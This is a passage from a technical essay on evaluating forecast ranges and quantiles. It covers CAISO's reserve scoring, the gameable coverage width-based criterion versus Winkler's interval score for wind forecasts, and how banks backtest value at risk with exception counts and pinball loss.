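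*Imbalance Reserves (IR) Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary* (Steckel, 2025) describes the score that CAISO used in February 2025 to tune the regression for a new reserve that it would buy a day ahead. The score combines coverage, requirement and average exceedance. CAISO calculated these three measures for upward and downward bounds, for all hours and for peak hours, and for seven utility areas, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 7 = 84 values. It then normalized the values so that lower is always better, with coverage scored by its distance from the target, and averaged them with equal weights.

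Hscore uses the same three quantities as the identity, but it adds all three instead of multiplying two of them. Average exceedance is calculated only over the misses, so it can get worse when a bound improves. Suppose a bound of 1,400 MW fails in 2 hours out of 40, once by 10 MW and once by 500 MW. The average exceedance is 255 MW. Raising the bound by 10 MW covers the small miss and leaves one miss of 490 MW. Coverage improves from 95% to exactly 97.5% and the pinball loss falls, but average exceedance nearly doubles. A third of Hscore's values would therefore get much worse.

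Normalization causes a different problem. Steckel describes this step only as centring, scaling and standardizing. If it is done across the methods being compared, then with two methods the better one gets the same lead on every measure, however small the real difference, and Hscore just counts wins. On Jeong's figures for the upper bound, the histogram wins on coverage and average exceedance and the regression wins on requirement, both over all hours and at the peak, so the histogram wins four to two. The histogram would still win four to two if the regression had saved 1,000 MW of reserve instead of 143.

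The weights can also reverse the result. Steckel's example of unequal weights is 0.6 for requirement and 0.2 each for coverage and exceedance. With those, the regression beats the histogram by 0.6 to 0.4 on the same figures. The identity leaves no weights to choose, because the quantile level already fixes the weight of a megawatt of reserve relative to a megawatt of shortage. Steckel lists the pinball loss among other metrics that an Hscore could include.

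Equal weights across areas also give a small utility as much influence as a large one. In the three-area market that opened in 2026, CAISO's own area accounted for roughly 70% of the reserve requirement, but equal weights would give it a third of the score.

CAISO did not rely on Hscore alone. Steckel also compared the measures area by area in a simulation of about 70,000 intervals per area, from May 2022 to May 2024. One test lowered a cap on the bounds from the 99th percentile of past errors to the 98.5th. Requirements fell and exceedance rose. In most areas, exceedance rose by a larger percentage than requirements fell, and in several areas coverage dropped further below 97.5%. Steckel recommended keeping the cap at the 99th percentile.

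A larger percentage rise in exceedance does not settle that question. In Jeong's all-hours figures for the regression, the reserve term is 34.2 and the shortfall term is 12.8. If coverage stayed the same, a 1% cut in requirement would therefore be worthwhile unless average exceedance rose by more than about 2.7%. Coverage also fell, so that threshold is lower, and Steckel's recommendation may well have been right. Using the identity would have settled the question directly.

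In another of Steckel's tests, CAISO removed faulty records from the history that the regression learns from. In one region, 21 and 22 June both had monsoon conditions, but a computer fault also corrupted the data on the 22nd. An algorithm flagged the faulty records and kept the real storm. Removing such records greatly reduced exceedance in a couple of areas with poor data. Any measure of extremes has to separate faulty records from real storms, because deleting a storm makes a method look safer than it is.

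### Counting the money

Scott Harvey, a member of the Market Surveillance Committee, proposed measuring the reserve's benefit in dollars and subtracting its cost. In *Mosaic Metrics Discussion* (2024), he argued that a score should show whether a forecasting method is worth using, as well as whether it beats another method.

The proposal first dealt with the existing process, in which CAISO starts up extra power stations the day before if it expects to need them. Suppose 2,000 MW of cover is forecast to be needed in some hour. Stations already running can provide 1,500 MW, so CAISO commits another 500 MW at a cost of $20,000. If the error is 1,800 MW, 300 of those 500 MW were needed. At Harvey's example value of $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the benefit is $300,000 and the score is $280,000. If the error is only 1,200 MW, the running stations would have been enough, and the score is −$20,000.

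A score below zero over a long period means the forecast costs more than it is worth. A large error on a day with plenty of cheap capacity hardly changes the score, because the error does little harm.

For reserves bought a day ahead, Harvey simplified the formula to the smaller of the actual error and the reserve bought, times the value, minus the cost of the reserve. This is the identity in dollars. Let $V$ be the value of covering a megawatt, $p$ the price of reserving one, and count a downward error as zero. Then

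$$V\min(y,q)-p\,q \;=\; V\,y-V\left[\frac{p}{V}\,q+(y-q)_+\right].$$

The bracket is the pinball loss with $1-t=p/V$, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the bound. If prices stayed constant, Harvey's score would therefore rank methods exactly as the pinball loss does at the level $1-p/V$. With $V$ at $1,000, that level is 97.5% when reserve costs $25 and 99.5% when it costs $5. CAISO's 97.5% target thus implies that shortage always costs 40 times as much as reserve, whereas Harvey's score uses actual prices.

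Harvey acknowledged the score's drawbacks. Only one method is in use at a time, so scoring a rival means guessing what CAISO would have bought and at what price. The score also mixes forecast quality with purchasing efficiency, and it does not measure whether the reserved stations were in the right place or performed when called on. The $1,000 value is a judgement, and Harvey suggested a lower one for small shortfalls, which operators can manage cheaply.

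### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two and a half years after the switch, the two methods still gave similar bounds. *Western Energy Imbalance Market Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Metrics Report covering Q3 2025* (Narasimhan, 2025) found that the regression's bounds were somewhat lower on average across most hours and areas, varied more widely, and sometimes fell to zero. The caps limited the regression's upper bound in about 7% of intervals and its lower bound in about 9%.

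Narasimhan also found that coverage in the hourly test of utilities was much worse at the end of the hour than at the beginning. The bounds describe how far forecasts move in 45 to 55 minutes, but the forecasts in the test are up to about 100 minutes old by the end of the hour. A single coverage figure for the whole hour would not have shown this difference.

CAISO launched the new reserve on 1 May 2026, in a day-ahead market that it shares with two areas run by the utility PacifiCorp. It buys the reserve against a demand curve capped at $55 per megawatt-hour, so it can accept less cover when reserve becomes too expensive. In a February presentation, *EDAM Imbalance Reserve Costs* (2026), Harvey judged the simulated costs of upward reserve to be well above what an efficient market should produce. They were around $20 on a normal October day and $40 in a high-load case.

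Actual prices were much lower, below $5 in most hours (Hildebrandt 2026, *Department of Market Monitoring report*). From May to July, the upward reserve cost about $7.9 million and the downward reserve about $2.7 million. At $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the upward reserve would have paid for itself by covering 7,900 megawatt-hours of error that nothing else could have covered, an average of 3.6 MW over the three months.

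CAISO's July report showed that the grid used little of the reserve, and that other power stations and extra imports covered most of the forecast error. Harvey's simplified formula would still credit the reserve with covering the error, because it omits the step that subtracts capacity already available. On these results, the formula would overstate the reserve's benefit.

The Six Cities, a group of southern Californian cities with their own electricity utilities, asked whether CAISO was buying the right amount of reserve. CAISO replied in *ISO's Responses to Stakeholder Comments for June's report* (2026) that it was still evaluating the reserve's performance. Low use alone is weak evidence that CAISO buys too much, because a correct 97.5% bound leaves most of the reserve idle in most hours. The July report's evidence was no stronger. It showed only that the average error lay within the reserves,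 which would be true of almost any bound. The useful measures are how often errors exceeded the bound and by how much.

The drop in manual forecast increases was better evidence. Before the new reserve, operators often raised the demand forecast by hand to get more capacity. They did so 61% of the time in July 2025 and 19% of the time in July 2026. Hildebrandt reported that the average adjustment fell from 835 MW to 125 MW. CAISO attributed the decline to both the reserve and capacity sharing with PacifiCorp, and it is unclear from these figures how much each contributed.

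The market monitor thought the percentile was too high. In CAISO's *Comments on 3/24 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group* (2026; DAME is the package of market changes that included the new reserve), it noted that operators had based their manual adjustments on the 75th percentile or lower on the vast majority of days. In *DMM comments on DAME configurable parameters Apr 16 2026 working group presentation* (2026), the monitor supported CAISO's use of a reduced percentile and recommended considering further cuts, depending on results. An opposing commenter argued in CAISO's *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* (2026) that the demand curve should limit the cost instead.

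The two sides disagree about $V$, the cost of a missing megawatt in the formula $1-p/V$. With reserve at $5, a 75% bound makes sense only if that cost is about $20, meaning the grid can easily buy what it lacks. A 97.5% bound at the same price implies a cost of $200. The evidence from July, when other sources met most of the error, supports the monitor's position for ordinary days. It is much less informative about the days the reserve exists for, when every area in the West is short at once.

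### One peak a season: Australia

California's sample is large, with more than 23,000 intervals of 15 minutes from February to September 2023. But errors in neighbouring intervals had a correlation of 0.78, so one evening of poor forecasts could account for many misses. Formal tests of coverage, which bank regulators use on trading losses, also have to deal with this kind of clustering.

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) has far less data for checking its forecasts. For each region, it forecasts a level that the season's highest demand should exceed only one year in ten. Investors and governments use such forecasts to decide how much capacity to build. Each region has one peak per season, and the main eastern grid has five regions, so a summer yields five outcomes.

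One summer's five outcomes are far too few to check a stated probability. Even if the true chance of exceeding the level were 20%, twice the stated 10%, and the regions were independent, about a third of summers would pass with no exceedance. Ten summers give fifty outcomes, of which about five should be exceedances, but these are less informative than fifty independent trials because one heatwave can cover several states. The identity still holds for AEMO's forecasts, but its shortfall term would depend on about five events in a decade.

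## Wind power ranges: a criterion that could be gamed, and the interval score

Wind, solar and demand are the three sources of the net load error that CAISO has to cover. Wind farm forecasters often give a range for output with a stated probability, and the farm's owner uses it to decide how much power to sell in advance. *The Cost of Coverage* (Somers, 2026) explains that British farms settle any difference between sales and output every half-hour at a balancing price. On 8 January 2025, a shortfall in forecast wind helped push prices to £2,900 per megawatt-hour.

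A useful range has to be narrow and still reach its stated coverage. From about 2010, one group of engineers judged ranges by a single number that combined width and coverage, and other forecasters then showed that this number could be gamed.

### The coverage width-based criterion

Abbas Khosravi, Saeid Nahavandi and their co-authors built a neural network that directly outputs the lower and upper ends of a range. They proposed the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) as the single number to minimize in training, and also used it to compare finished forecasts of electricity demand, prices and wind power. For example, *Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm power generation forecasts* (Khosravi, Nahavandi and Creighton, 2013) tested the network against a method that refits a model to many resampled copies of the data.

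Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training*, give the original formula. Let $W$ be the average width of the ranges, divided by the gap between the largest and smallest outcomes. Let $C$ be the measured coverage and $T$ the target. Then

$$\mathrm{CWC}=\begin{cases} W & \text{if } C\ge T,\\ W\left(1+e^{\eta(T-C)}\right) & \text{if } C<T.\end{cases}$$

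The constant $\eta$, usually 50, sets how fast the penalty grows. For a target of 90%, the width is multiplied as follows.

| Measured coverage | Multiplier on the width |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | 1 |
| 89.9% | 2.05 |
| 89% | 2.6 |
| 85% | 13 |
| 80% | 149 |
| 0% | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |

The CWC depends only on width once a set of ranges reaches its target coverage, but it doubles just below the target. This jump makes the CWC erratic even for a perfect forecaster, whose measured coverage will fall slightly short of 90% in about half of all samples. With 1,000 independent outcomes, a coverage of 89% is unlucky but ordinary, and it multiplies the score by 2.6.

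### Two ways to beat it

The CWC multiplies the width of the ranges by an exponential penalty. A forecaster who names a single number each day has ranges of zero width and so gets a CWC of zero, the best possible score, despite almost never covering the outcome. Kabir and colleagues, who include Khosravi and Nahavandi, acknowledge that networks trained on the original formula frequently produced zero-width ranges.

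Zero-width ranges are at least easy to spot, because their coverage is terrible. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, gave a more damaging example in which the coverage is exactly right. They took outcomes between 0 and 1 that mostly fall near the two ends, much like a farm that is usually either almost idle or almost at full output. The chance that an outcome is at or below $x$ is

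$$G(x)=4\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^3+\tfrac12 .$$

The 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.017 and 0.983, so the perfect 90% range has a width and a CWC of 0.966. A second forecaster knows only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1. On a random 90% of days they issue the range 0 to 1, which always covers the outcome. On the other days they issue the single value 0.5, which never does. Their coverage is 90% and their average width is 0.9, so their CWC is 0.9, which beats the perfect forecast.

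Pinson and Tastu concluded that the CWC is not a proper score and that comparisons based on it could not be relied on. They pointed out that simple proper scores for ranges already existed, starting with one Robert Winkler published in 1972.

### Repairs, replies and continued use

Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014), in *Closure to the Discussion*, replied by analysing how the CWC had affected their wind results and discussing alternatives. According to Kabir and colleagues, the reply moved the penalty out of the product:

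$$\mathrm{CWC}=W+e^{\eta(T-C)}\quad\text{if } C<T,\qquad \mathrm{CWC}=W\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

A forecaster with zero-width ranges now receives the full penalty of 3.5 × 10¹⁹. But this repair does not address Pinson and Tastu's example, in which a forecaster mixes full and empty ranges. That forecaster is exactly as likely as the perfect forecaster to fall short of 90% in any sample, and always has a lower width.

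Later versions have the same weakness. One subtracts 1 from the exponential so that the score no longer jumps at the target. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), a paper on wind power, added a small constant so that the score does not vanish at zero width. *Computation of Ultra-Short-Term Prediction Intervals of the Power Prosumption* (2023) again multiplied the width by an exponential, but without the jump.

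All these formulas ignore how far outside the range an outcome falls. Kabir and colleagues observed that networks trained only on width and coverage tend to keep their ranges narrow in critical situations, such as a sudden rise or fall in output, and then miss by a lot. They added the average distance of the misses to their criterion. Because they average over misses only, widening a range to cover a near miss can raise the average, which is the same fault that CAISO's Hscore had.

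The CWC is still in use. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues compare calibration measures in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025, revised April 2026), using the original multiplicative CWC formula with $\eta$ = 50. They state that it reaches its minimum of zero at zero width, but do not list this as a drawback. They call the CWC "the most reliable metric across all benchmarks", although they recommend a different measure that needs no constant like $\eta$.

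Their main evidence is a simulation. They generated perfectly calibrated forecasts, distorted them in four ways, and recorded whether each measure got worse by at least 3%. The CWC usually did. When they shrank every stated standard deviation by 10%, most proper scores did not reach that threshold.

This result is real, but the threshold explains much of it. Under a bell curve, shrinking a 90% range by 10% lowers its coverage to 86% and raises its average interval score by only 1.5%. The same change multiplies the CWC by about seven. The CWC is therefore sensitive to low coverage. The test did not include a forecaster trying to beat the score, the case that matters when the score decides whose forecast is better.

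### Winkler's interval score

For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-a$, the interval score is

$$S=(u-l)+\frac2a\Bigl[(l-y)_+ + (y-u)_+\Bigr].$$

The interval score is the width of the range plus $2/a$ times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% range, $a$ is 0.1, so the factor is 20. Suppose a hospital forecaster gives 80 to 130 arrivals as the 90% range. If 103 patients arrive, the score is the width, 50. If 150 arrive, the outcome is 20 above the range and the score is 50 + 20 × 20 = 450.

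The score is a sum of two pinball losses, one for each end of the range. The lower end should be the quantile at level $a/2$ and the upper end the quantile at level $1-a/2$, which are 5% and 95% here. The proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{1-a/2}(u,y)&=\tfrac a2\,(u-y)+(y-u)_+\\
L_{a/2}(l,y)&=\tfrac a2\,(y-l)+(l-y)_+\\
\tfrac2a\bigl[L_{a/2}(l,y)+L_{1-a/2}(u,y)\bigr]&=(u-l)+\tfrac2a\bigl[(l-y)_++(y-u)_+\bigr]
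\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the form of the pinball loss that combined CAISO's requirement and exceedance into one score, and the second is its mirror image. Adding them cancels $y$ from the first terms and leaves the width. On the bad Friday, the loss is 0.95 × 20 = 19 for the upper end and 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 for the lower. Their sum is 22.5, and multiplying by 20 gives 450.

Each pinball loss depends on only one end of the range, so a forecaster minimizes both expected losses, and therefore the expected interval score, by reporting their honest 5% and 95% quantiles.

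The interval score also penalizes Pinson and Tastu's trick. The perfect range, which scored 0.966 on the CWC, has an average interval score of 0.983, while the mixture of full and empty ranges scores worse, at 1.65. On the days when that forecaster gives only the value 0.5, the outcome is 0.375 away on average, which adds an average penalty of 7.5 points.

### Why the factor is 20

Raising the upper end of a range by one patient adds 1 point every day and saves 20 points on days when the outcome lies above the range. These balance when the outcome lies above the range one day in twenty, so the upper end should be at the 95% quantile. With a penalty factor of $k$, the best range leaves a $1/k$ chance of the outcome falling beyond each end. The best range is therefore the 80% range for a factor of 10 and the 95% range for a factor of 40.

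A hospital manager who thinks a penalty of 20 is too lenient might therefore double it while still asking for a 90% range. The expected scores below are for a forecaster who believes arrivals follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15.

| Factor | 90% range (75 to 125) | 95% range (71 to 129) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61.9 | 64.5 |
| 40 | 74.4 | 70.1 |

With the factor at 40, the forecaster can expect a better score by submitting their 95% range and labelling it 90%, so the manager gets wider ranges with a misleading label. The sound way to get a harsher penalty is to ask for a 95% range, for which 40 is the correct factor.

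The two ends of the range can also have different quantile levels. A wind farm owner may fear producing too little power more than too much, because buying the missing power during a shortage can be very expensive. The owner could ask for the 2.5% and 90% quantiles and set a penalty of 40 for each unit the outcome falls below the range and 10 for each unit above it. That range should cover 87.5% of outcomes.

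*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) describes a large family of proper scores for a range with equal risk at each end, including Winkler's. Winkler's is the only choice if adding the same amount to the forecast and the outcome must leave the score unchanged. Given a smoothness condition, it is also the only choice if switching from megawatts to kilowatts must only rescale the scores.

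They also proved that, for practically relevant kinds of distribution, no scoring function makes the shortest range with a given coverage the best report. The CWC was meant to find that range. The theorem does not strictly apply to the CWC, because it covers scores calculated for each outcome and then averaged, while the CWC measures coverage over a whole sample. Still, it suggests that the CWC's goal was a problem as well as its formula.

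### The two scores on wind data

Kabir and colleagues trained networks to forecast Britain's total wind power five minutes ahead. For each target, they trained 500 networks on the CWC and 500 on a criterion by Can Wan and co-authors, which adds a coverage term to a rescaled interval score. They reported the average width of the forecast intervals and the average distance by which misses fell outside them, both as percentages of the range of outcomes. Multiplying that distance by the share of misses and by $2/a$, then adding the width, gives an approximate interval score.

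| Target coverage | Criterion used in training | Width | Average miss | Approximate interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | CWC | 5.42 | 1.23 | 7.8 |
| 95% | Wan | 7.74 | 0.41 | 8.5 |
| 90% | CWC | 4.61 | 2.08 | 8.7 |
| 90% | Wan | 6.87 | 0.39 | 7.6 |
| 80% | CWC | 3.23 | 2.74 | 8.7 |
| 80% | Wan | 5.06 | 0.24 | 5.5 |

Average coverage was within about 0.3 points of the target in every row, so the narrower ranges score better on the CWC at all three levels. They have a better interval score only at 95%. At 80%, the networks trained on the CWC have ranges about a third narrower, but their misses are eleven times as large and their interval score is more than 50% worse. These scores are rough because they come from multiplying averages taken over many networks, but the gap at 80% is too large for that to matter.

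Somers compared six forecasting methods at two British wind farms, and the results for one, Kelmarsh, show the opposite failure. The ranges are for the next day's output as a share of the farm's capacity, with a target coverage of 90%. ARIMA is a classical statistical model that uses only past output, and LightGBM here refers to a machine-learning form of quantile regression. The CWC column is calculated from Somers's figures using the original formula.

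| Forecast | Coverage | Width | Interval score | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 92% | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| LightGBM | 83% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 13 |
| LightGBM, widened | 90% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

ARIMA's range covers most of what the farm could produce, so it gives the owner very little information. Yet the CWC ranks it far ahead of LightGBM's original range, which is less than half as wide. Somers then widened the LightGBM ranges by an amount based on their recent misses. This small correction cut the CWC by a factor of about 30, assuming the measured coverage was at least 90%. If it was slightly below, the corrected CWC would be about twice as high.

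The interval score barely changed. That stability makes it better for ranking forecasts, but it can also hide poor coverage. A coverage shortfall of seven percentage points worsened LightGBM's score by only about 2%. To address this, *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for coverage below a tolerance, which gives forecasters a reason to make their ranges wider than they believe is right. Reporting coverage beside the score avoids this problem. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2025) and *CoCopula* (2026) both report coverage, width and the interval score separately.

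Overall coverage can be misleading too. After widening, all of Somers's day-ahead forecasts covered close to 90% of outcomes, but several covered too many in light winds and too few in strong winds. Somers then made a separate correction for each band of forecast wind speed. For ARIMA at Kelmarsh, this changed overall coverage only from 90% to 91%, but improved the interval score from 1.06 to 0.91. Across both farms, the energy that fell outside the ranges in strong winds dropped by more than 40%. However, the correction relies on the weather forecast, and when winds forecast to be average turned out strong, coverage was only about 55%.

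The interval score needs a lot of data, because a few large misses can dominate it. In *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*, Messner, Pinson and colleagues illustrate the general problem of small samples with an Australian wind farm. They fitted one model to minimize absolute error and another to minimize squared error. The absolute-error model had the lower absolute error over 6,789 hours, as expected, but the higher one over just the first 200 hours. A 90% range would miss only about 20 times in 200 hours, often several hours in a row.

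### Forecasting competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis organized the M4 competition of 2018, which had 100,000 series, including sales, wages and populations. Entrants could submit a 95% range with each forecast. Series measured in millions would have dominated an average of the raw interval scores, so the organizers divided each score by the typical past change in that series from one season to the next. This changes how much each series counts but not the best range to report for any of them, because the divisor is fixed before the outcome is known.

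Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, won with a method that combined a classical smoothing formula with a neural network. The method's scaled interval score was 12.2, compared with 24.1 for a naive benchmark, and its ranges covered 94.8% of outcomes. The organizers noted that forecasters' ranges had usually been much too narrow, and that Smyl's method and the runner-up's were the first they knew of to avoid this.

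Economists also use the interval score. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, built ranges for growth and inflation by taking the International Monetary Fund's forecasts and adding and subtracting a quantile of its past errors. These ranges did about as well as more complex models, or better, on this score. Forecasting a country's growth with ranges at several coverage levels, such as 50% and 80%, gives several interval scores for one outcome. Forecasters of COVID-19 deaths averaged such scores into one.

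## Bank trading losses: counting the days that exceed the forecast

Banks and their regulators worry mainly about one end of the forecast range, which is how much the bank's trading could lose by tomorrow. They measure it with value at risk (VaR), the quantile of the bank's losses that it expects to exceed with only a small stated probability. A trading desk that reports a one-day 99% VaR of $2.4 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year.

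Regulators call a day an exception when a bank's trading loss exceeds its VaR. Since the late 1990s, they have judged banks' models by counting exceptions, regardless of how far each loss exceeds the VaR.

### From past price moves to a loss forecast

Many banks calculate VaR by historical simulation. The bank applies the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days to its current holdings, which gives 500 equally weighted scenarios for tomorrow's result. The fifth-worst is the 99% VaR. If the five worst are losses of $4.1, $3.3, $2.9, $2.6 and $2.4 million, the VaR is $2.4 million, and it would still be $2.4 million if the worst loss were $41 million instead of $4.1 million.

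The method adapts slowly. When a crisis follows a calm year, most of the scenarios still come from calm days, so the VaR is too low just when losses are growing. Banks may still use it, because the chapter on capital in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* lets supervisors accept historical simulation, random scenarios drawn from a model, or other suitable methods, as long as the model captures all the material risks.

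### The traffic-light test

The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors whose members write its standards into their own rules. Its current test is in the backtesting chapter of *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023. Every day, the bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with its actual profit or loss and with a hypothetical one, which is what the previous evening's holdings would have made or lost at today's prices. The bank counts the exceptions for each over 250 trading days, and the larger count determines its zone. A day with missing data counts as an exception.

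| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

The multiplier scales the capital requirement calculated with the bank's own model. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. Separately, any trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must switch to the regulators' standard formula.

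The zones are based on how many exceptions an accurate model is likely to have. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, such a model has five or fewer exceptions in 95.88% of 250-day samples and ten or fewer in 99.99%. Amber starts at the lowest count for which the share of samples with that many exceptions or fewer reaches 95%, and red starts where it reaches 99.99%.

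The Committee meant the higher multipliers to bring a faulty model back up to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a coverage of 98%. For a bell curve, the 99% quantile is 1.13 times the 98% quantile, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. The same calculation reproduces every other multiplier in the table to within 0.02. The Committee says concern about "fat tails", meaning extreme losses that are more common than a bell curve implies, was an important factor in the choice, but the multipliers include almost no margin for them.

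The multiplier therefore offsets an understated VaR without adding a penalty, and beyond ten exceptions it no longer fully offsets it. If a bank's model understates every loss by 30%, the bank holds at most 0.7 × 2.00 = 1.40 units of capital, compared with 1.50 for an accurate model in the green zone. The main deterrent is that the bank could lose permission to use its own model.

### Testing the count and the clustering

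Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave the standard statistical test of a count. For $x$ exceptions in $T$ days and a promised exception rate $p$, the test statistic is

$$LR=2\ln\frac{(x/T)^x\,(1-x/T)^{T-x}}{p^x\,(1-p)^{T-x}} .$$

The fraction compares how likely the record is at the observed rate with how likely it is at the rate the model predicts. If the model is accurate and the sample is large, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

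Seven exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2.8%, compared with the model's forecast of 1%. The test statistic is 2 × [7 ln(2.8) + 243 ln(0.972/0.99)] = 2 × (7.21 − 4.46) = 5.50, so the test rejects the model. With six exceptions the statistic is 3.56, and the test does not reject the model.

With no exceptions, the test statistic is 5.03, above the 3.84 cut-off, so Kupiec's test, unlike the traffic light, also rejects a model for being too cautious. But the Committee's figures show that an accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1% of samples and seven or more in 1.4%. The test therefore rejects an accurate model about 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended 5%. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, warned that the 3.84 cut-off may not suit samples of this size and found cut-offs by simulation instead.

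A bank can have the right number of exceptions but have them all in one week. Lopez explains that this happens when a model ignores changes in volatility, because its VaR is then too high in calm periods and too low in turbulent ones. Peter Christoffersen's test checks for this pattern by comparing the exception rate on days after an exception with the rate on days after an ordinary day. For an accurate model, the two rates are equal. The test adds a statistic for the difference to Kupiec's statistic and rejects the model if the total is above 5.99.

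Suppose a bank has four exceptions in 250 days, which gives a Kupiec statistic of 0.77. If the exceptions are scattered through the year, the clustering statistic is 0.13 and the total is 0.90. If they fall on four consecutive days, three of the four are followed by another exception, while only one of the 245 ordinary days is followed by one. The clustering statistic is then 23.5, and the model fails by a wide margin.

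However, the test only compares each day with the day before. If the four exceptions fall on alternate trading days, none directly follows another, and the clustering statistic is again 0.13, even though all four fall within seven trading days. Lopez notes that the test could be extended to longer gaps.

### What the count misses

A year of data contains too few exceptions to test a 99% VaR well. The Basel Committee published the probabilities of different exception counts for models whose true coverage is below 99%.

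| True coverage of the "99%" VaR | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A red result is almost never a false alarm. A green result is much less informative, since a model that produces twice the expected number of exceptions is still rated green 44% of the time. If losses follow a bell curve, a bank using that model holds about 12% too little capital. The Committee describes the chance of accepting an inaccurate model in the green zone as small, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 43.9%.

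These odds also depend on each day being independent of the others. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, an earlier version of its text, calls this the main assumption and acknowledges that such tests have limited power to distinguish good models from bad ones. The Committee still preferred a clear, imperfect rule to relying purely on supervisors' judgement.

More data would increase the test's power, but an exception count would still not reflect the size of the losses. Suppose two desks each report a VaR of $2.4 million and have three exceptions. One loses $2.5 million each time and the other loses $60 million each time. Both are in the green zone with the same multiplier, and both pass Kupiec's test.

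A bank can also pass by forecasting huge losses. A VaR of $1 billion every day would always keep a small desk in the green zone. Kupiec's test would reject it for having no exceptions, but the bank could avoid this by forecasting $1 billion on 245 days and zero on five days chosen at random. The desk will lose money on about half of those five days, so it will have two or three scattered exceptions and pass both tests. Only the capital requirement discourages this, because it rises with the bank's estimates of its risk.

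### Lopez's loss and the pinball loss

Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, proposed scoring each day instead of only counting exceptions. For a loss $y$ and a VaR of $q$, the score is

$$C(q,y)=\begin{cases}1+(y-q)^2 & \text{if } y>q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the supervisor adds it up over 250 days. In millions of dollars, the desk that loses $2.5 million three times scores 3.03 and the one that loses $60 million scores almost 10,000. The balance between the 1 and the square depends on the currency unit, though. An exceedance of $500,000 scores 1.25 in millions and 250,001 in thousands.

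Lopez tested the score and the two statistical tests on 1,000 simulated samples of 250 days, in which volatility rises after large moves and then fades. Lopez compared seven inaccurate models with the true one, and the table below shows results for four of them. The last two columns give the share of samples in which the model scored worse than the true model, first with each exception counted as 1 and then with the squared term included.

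| Model | Kupiec's test rejects | Christoffersen's test rejects | Worse than truth, count only | Worse than truth, with squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bell curve, variance a third too low | 52.3% | 56.3% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| Volatility averaged over recent days | 5.1% | 6.7% | 52.2% | 75.3% |
| Historical simulation, 500 days | 23.2% | 33.1% | 38.0% | 51.5% |
| Right volatility, tails too fat | 81.7% | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |

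Lopez set both tests to reject an accurate model 5% of the time, so they barely distinguished the volatility-averaging model from the true model. This matters little because the two models are close. The weak results against historical simulation matter more. Christoffersen's test, the better of the two, rejected it in only a third of samples. Adding the squared term raised the share of samples in which historical simulation scored worse than the true model from 38% to 51.5%.

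The last row shows a flaw in Lopez's score. A day without an exception scores zero however high the VaR was, so raising the VaR can improve the score but never worsen it. The fat-tailed model puts the 99% loss at 3.14 units of volatility instead of 2.33, so its VaR is about 35% too high. It would have no exceptions in about 81% of samples, which is why Kupiec's test rejects it so often, yet its Lopez score was never worse than the true model's. This simulation contradicts Lopez's claim that accurate estimates get the lowest score under very general conditions.

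The pinball loss also penalizes a VaR that is larger than the day's loss. For a 99% VaR, the penalty is 1 cent for each dollar by which the loss falls short of the VaR and 99 cents for each dollar by which it exceeds the VaR. The table gives the expected scores for a desk whose daily results follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of $1 million.

| VaR reported | Exceptions per year | Lopez's score per year | Pinball loss per day |
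|---|---|---|---|
| $1.86 million (20% too low) | 7.8 | 10.0 | $30,800 |
| $2.33 million (correct) | 2.5 | 3.0 | $26,700 |
| $3.14 million (35% too high) | 0.2 | 0.2 | $31,700 |
| $23.3 million (ten times too high) | 0 | 0 | $233,000 |

Lopez's score ranks the most absurd forecast first. The pinball loss ranks the correct one first.

With a small sample, the pinball loss can still favor the wrong forecast. In about one year in eight, the VaR that is 20% too low would by chance have a better pinball loss than the correct one. The traffic light would leave that VaR green roughly as often.

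The pinball loss also has no fixed passing score. A pinball loss of $26,700 a day might be good for one portfolio and bad for another, so a supervisor has to compare it with a second model's pinball loss on the same portfolio and days. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* notes that Nolde and Ziegel recommended such comparisons in 2017 alongside the traditional pass-or-fail tests.

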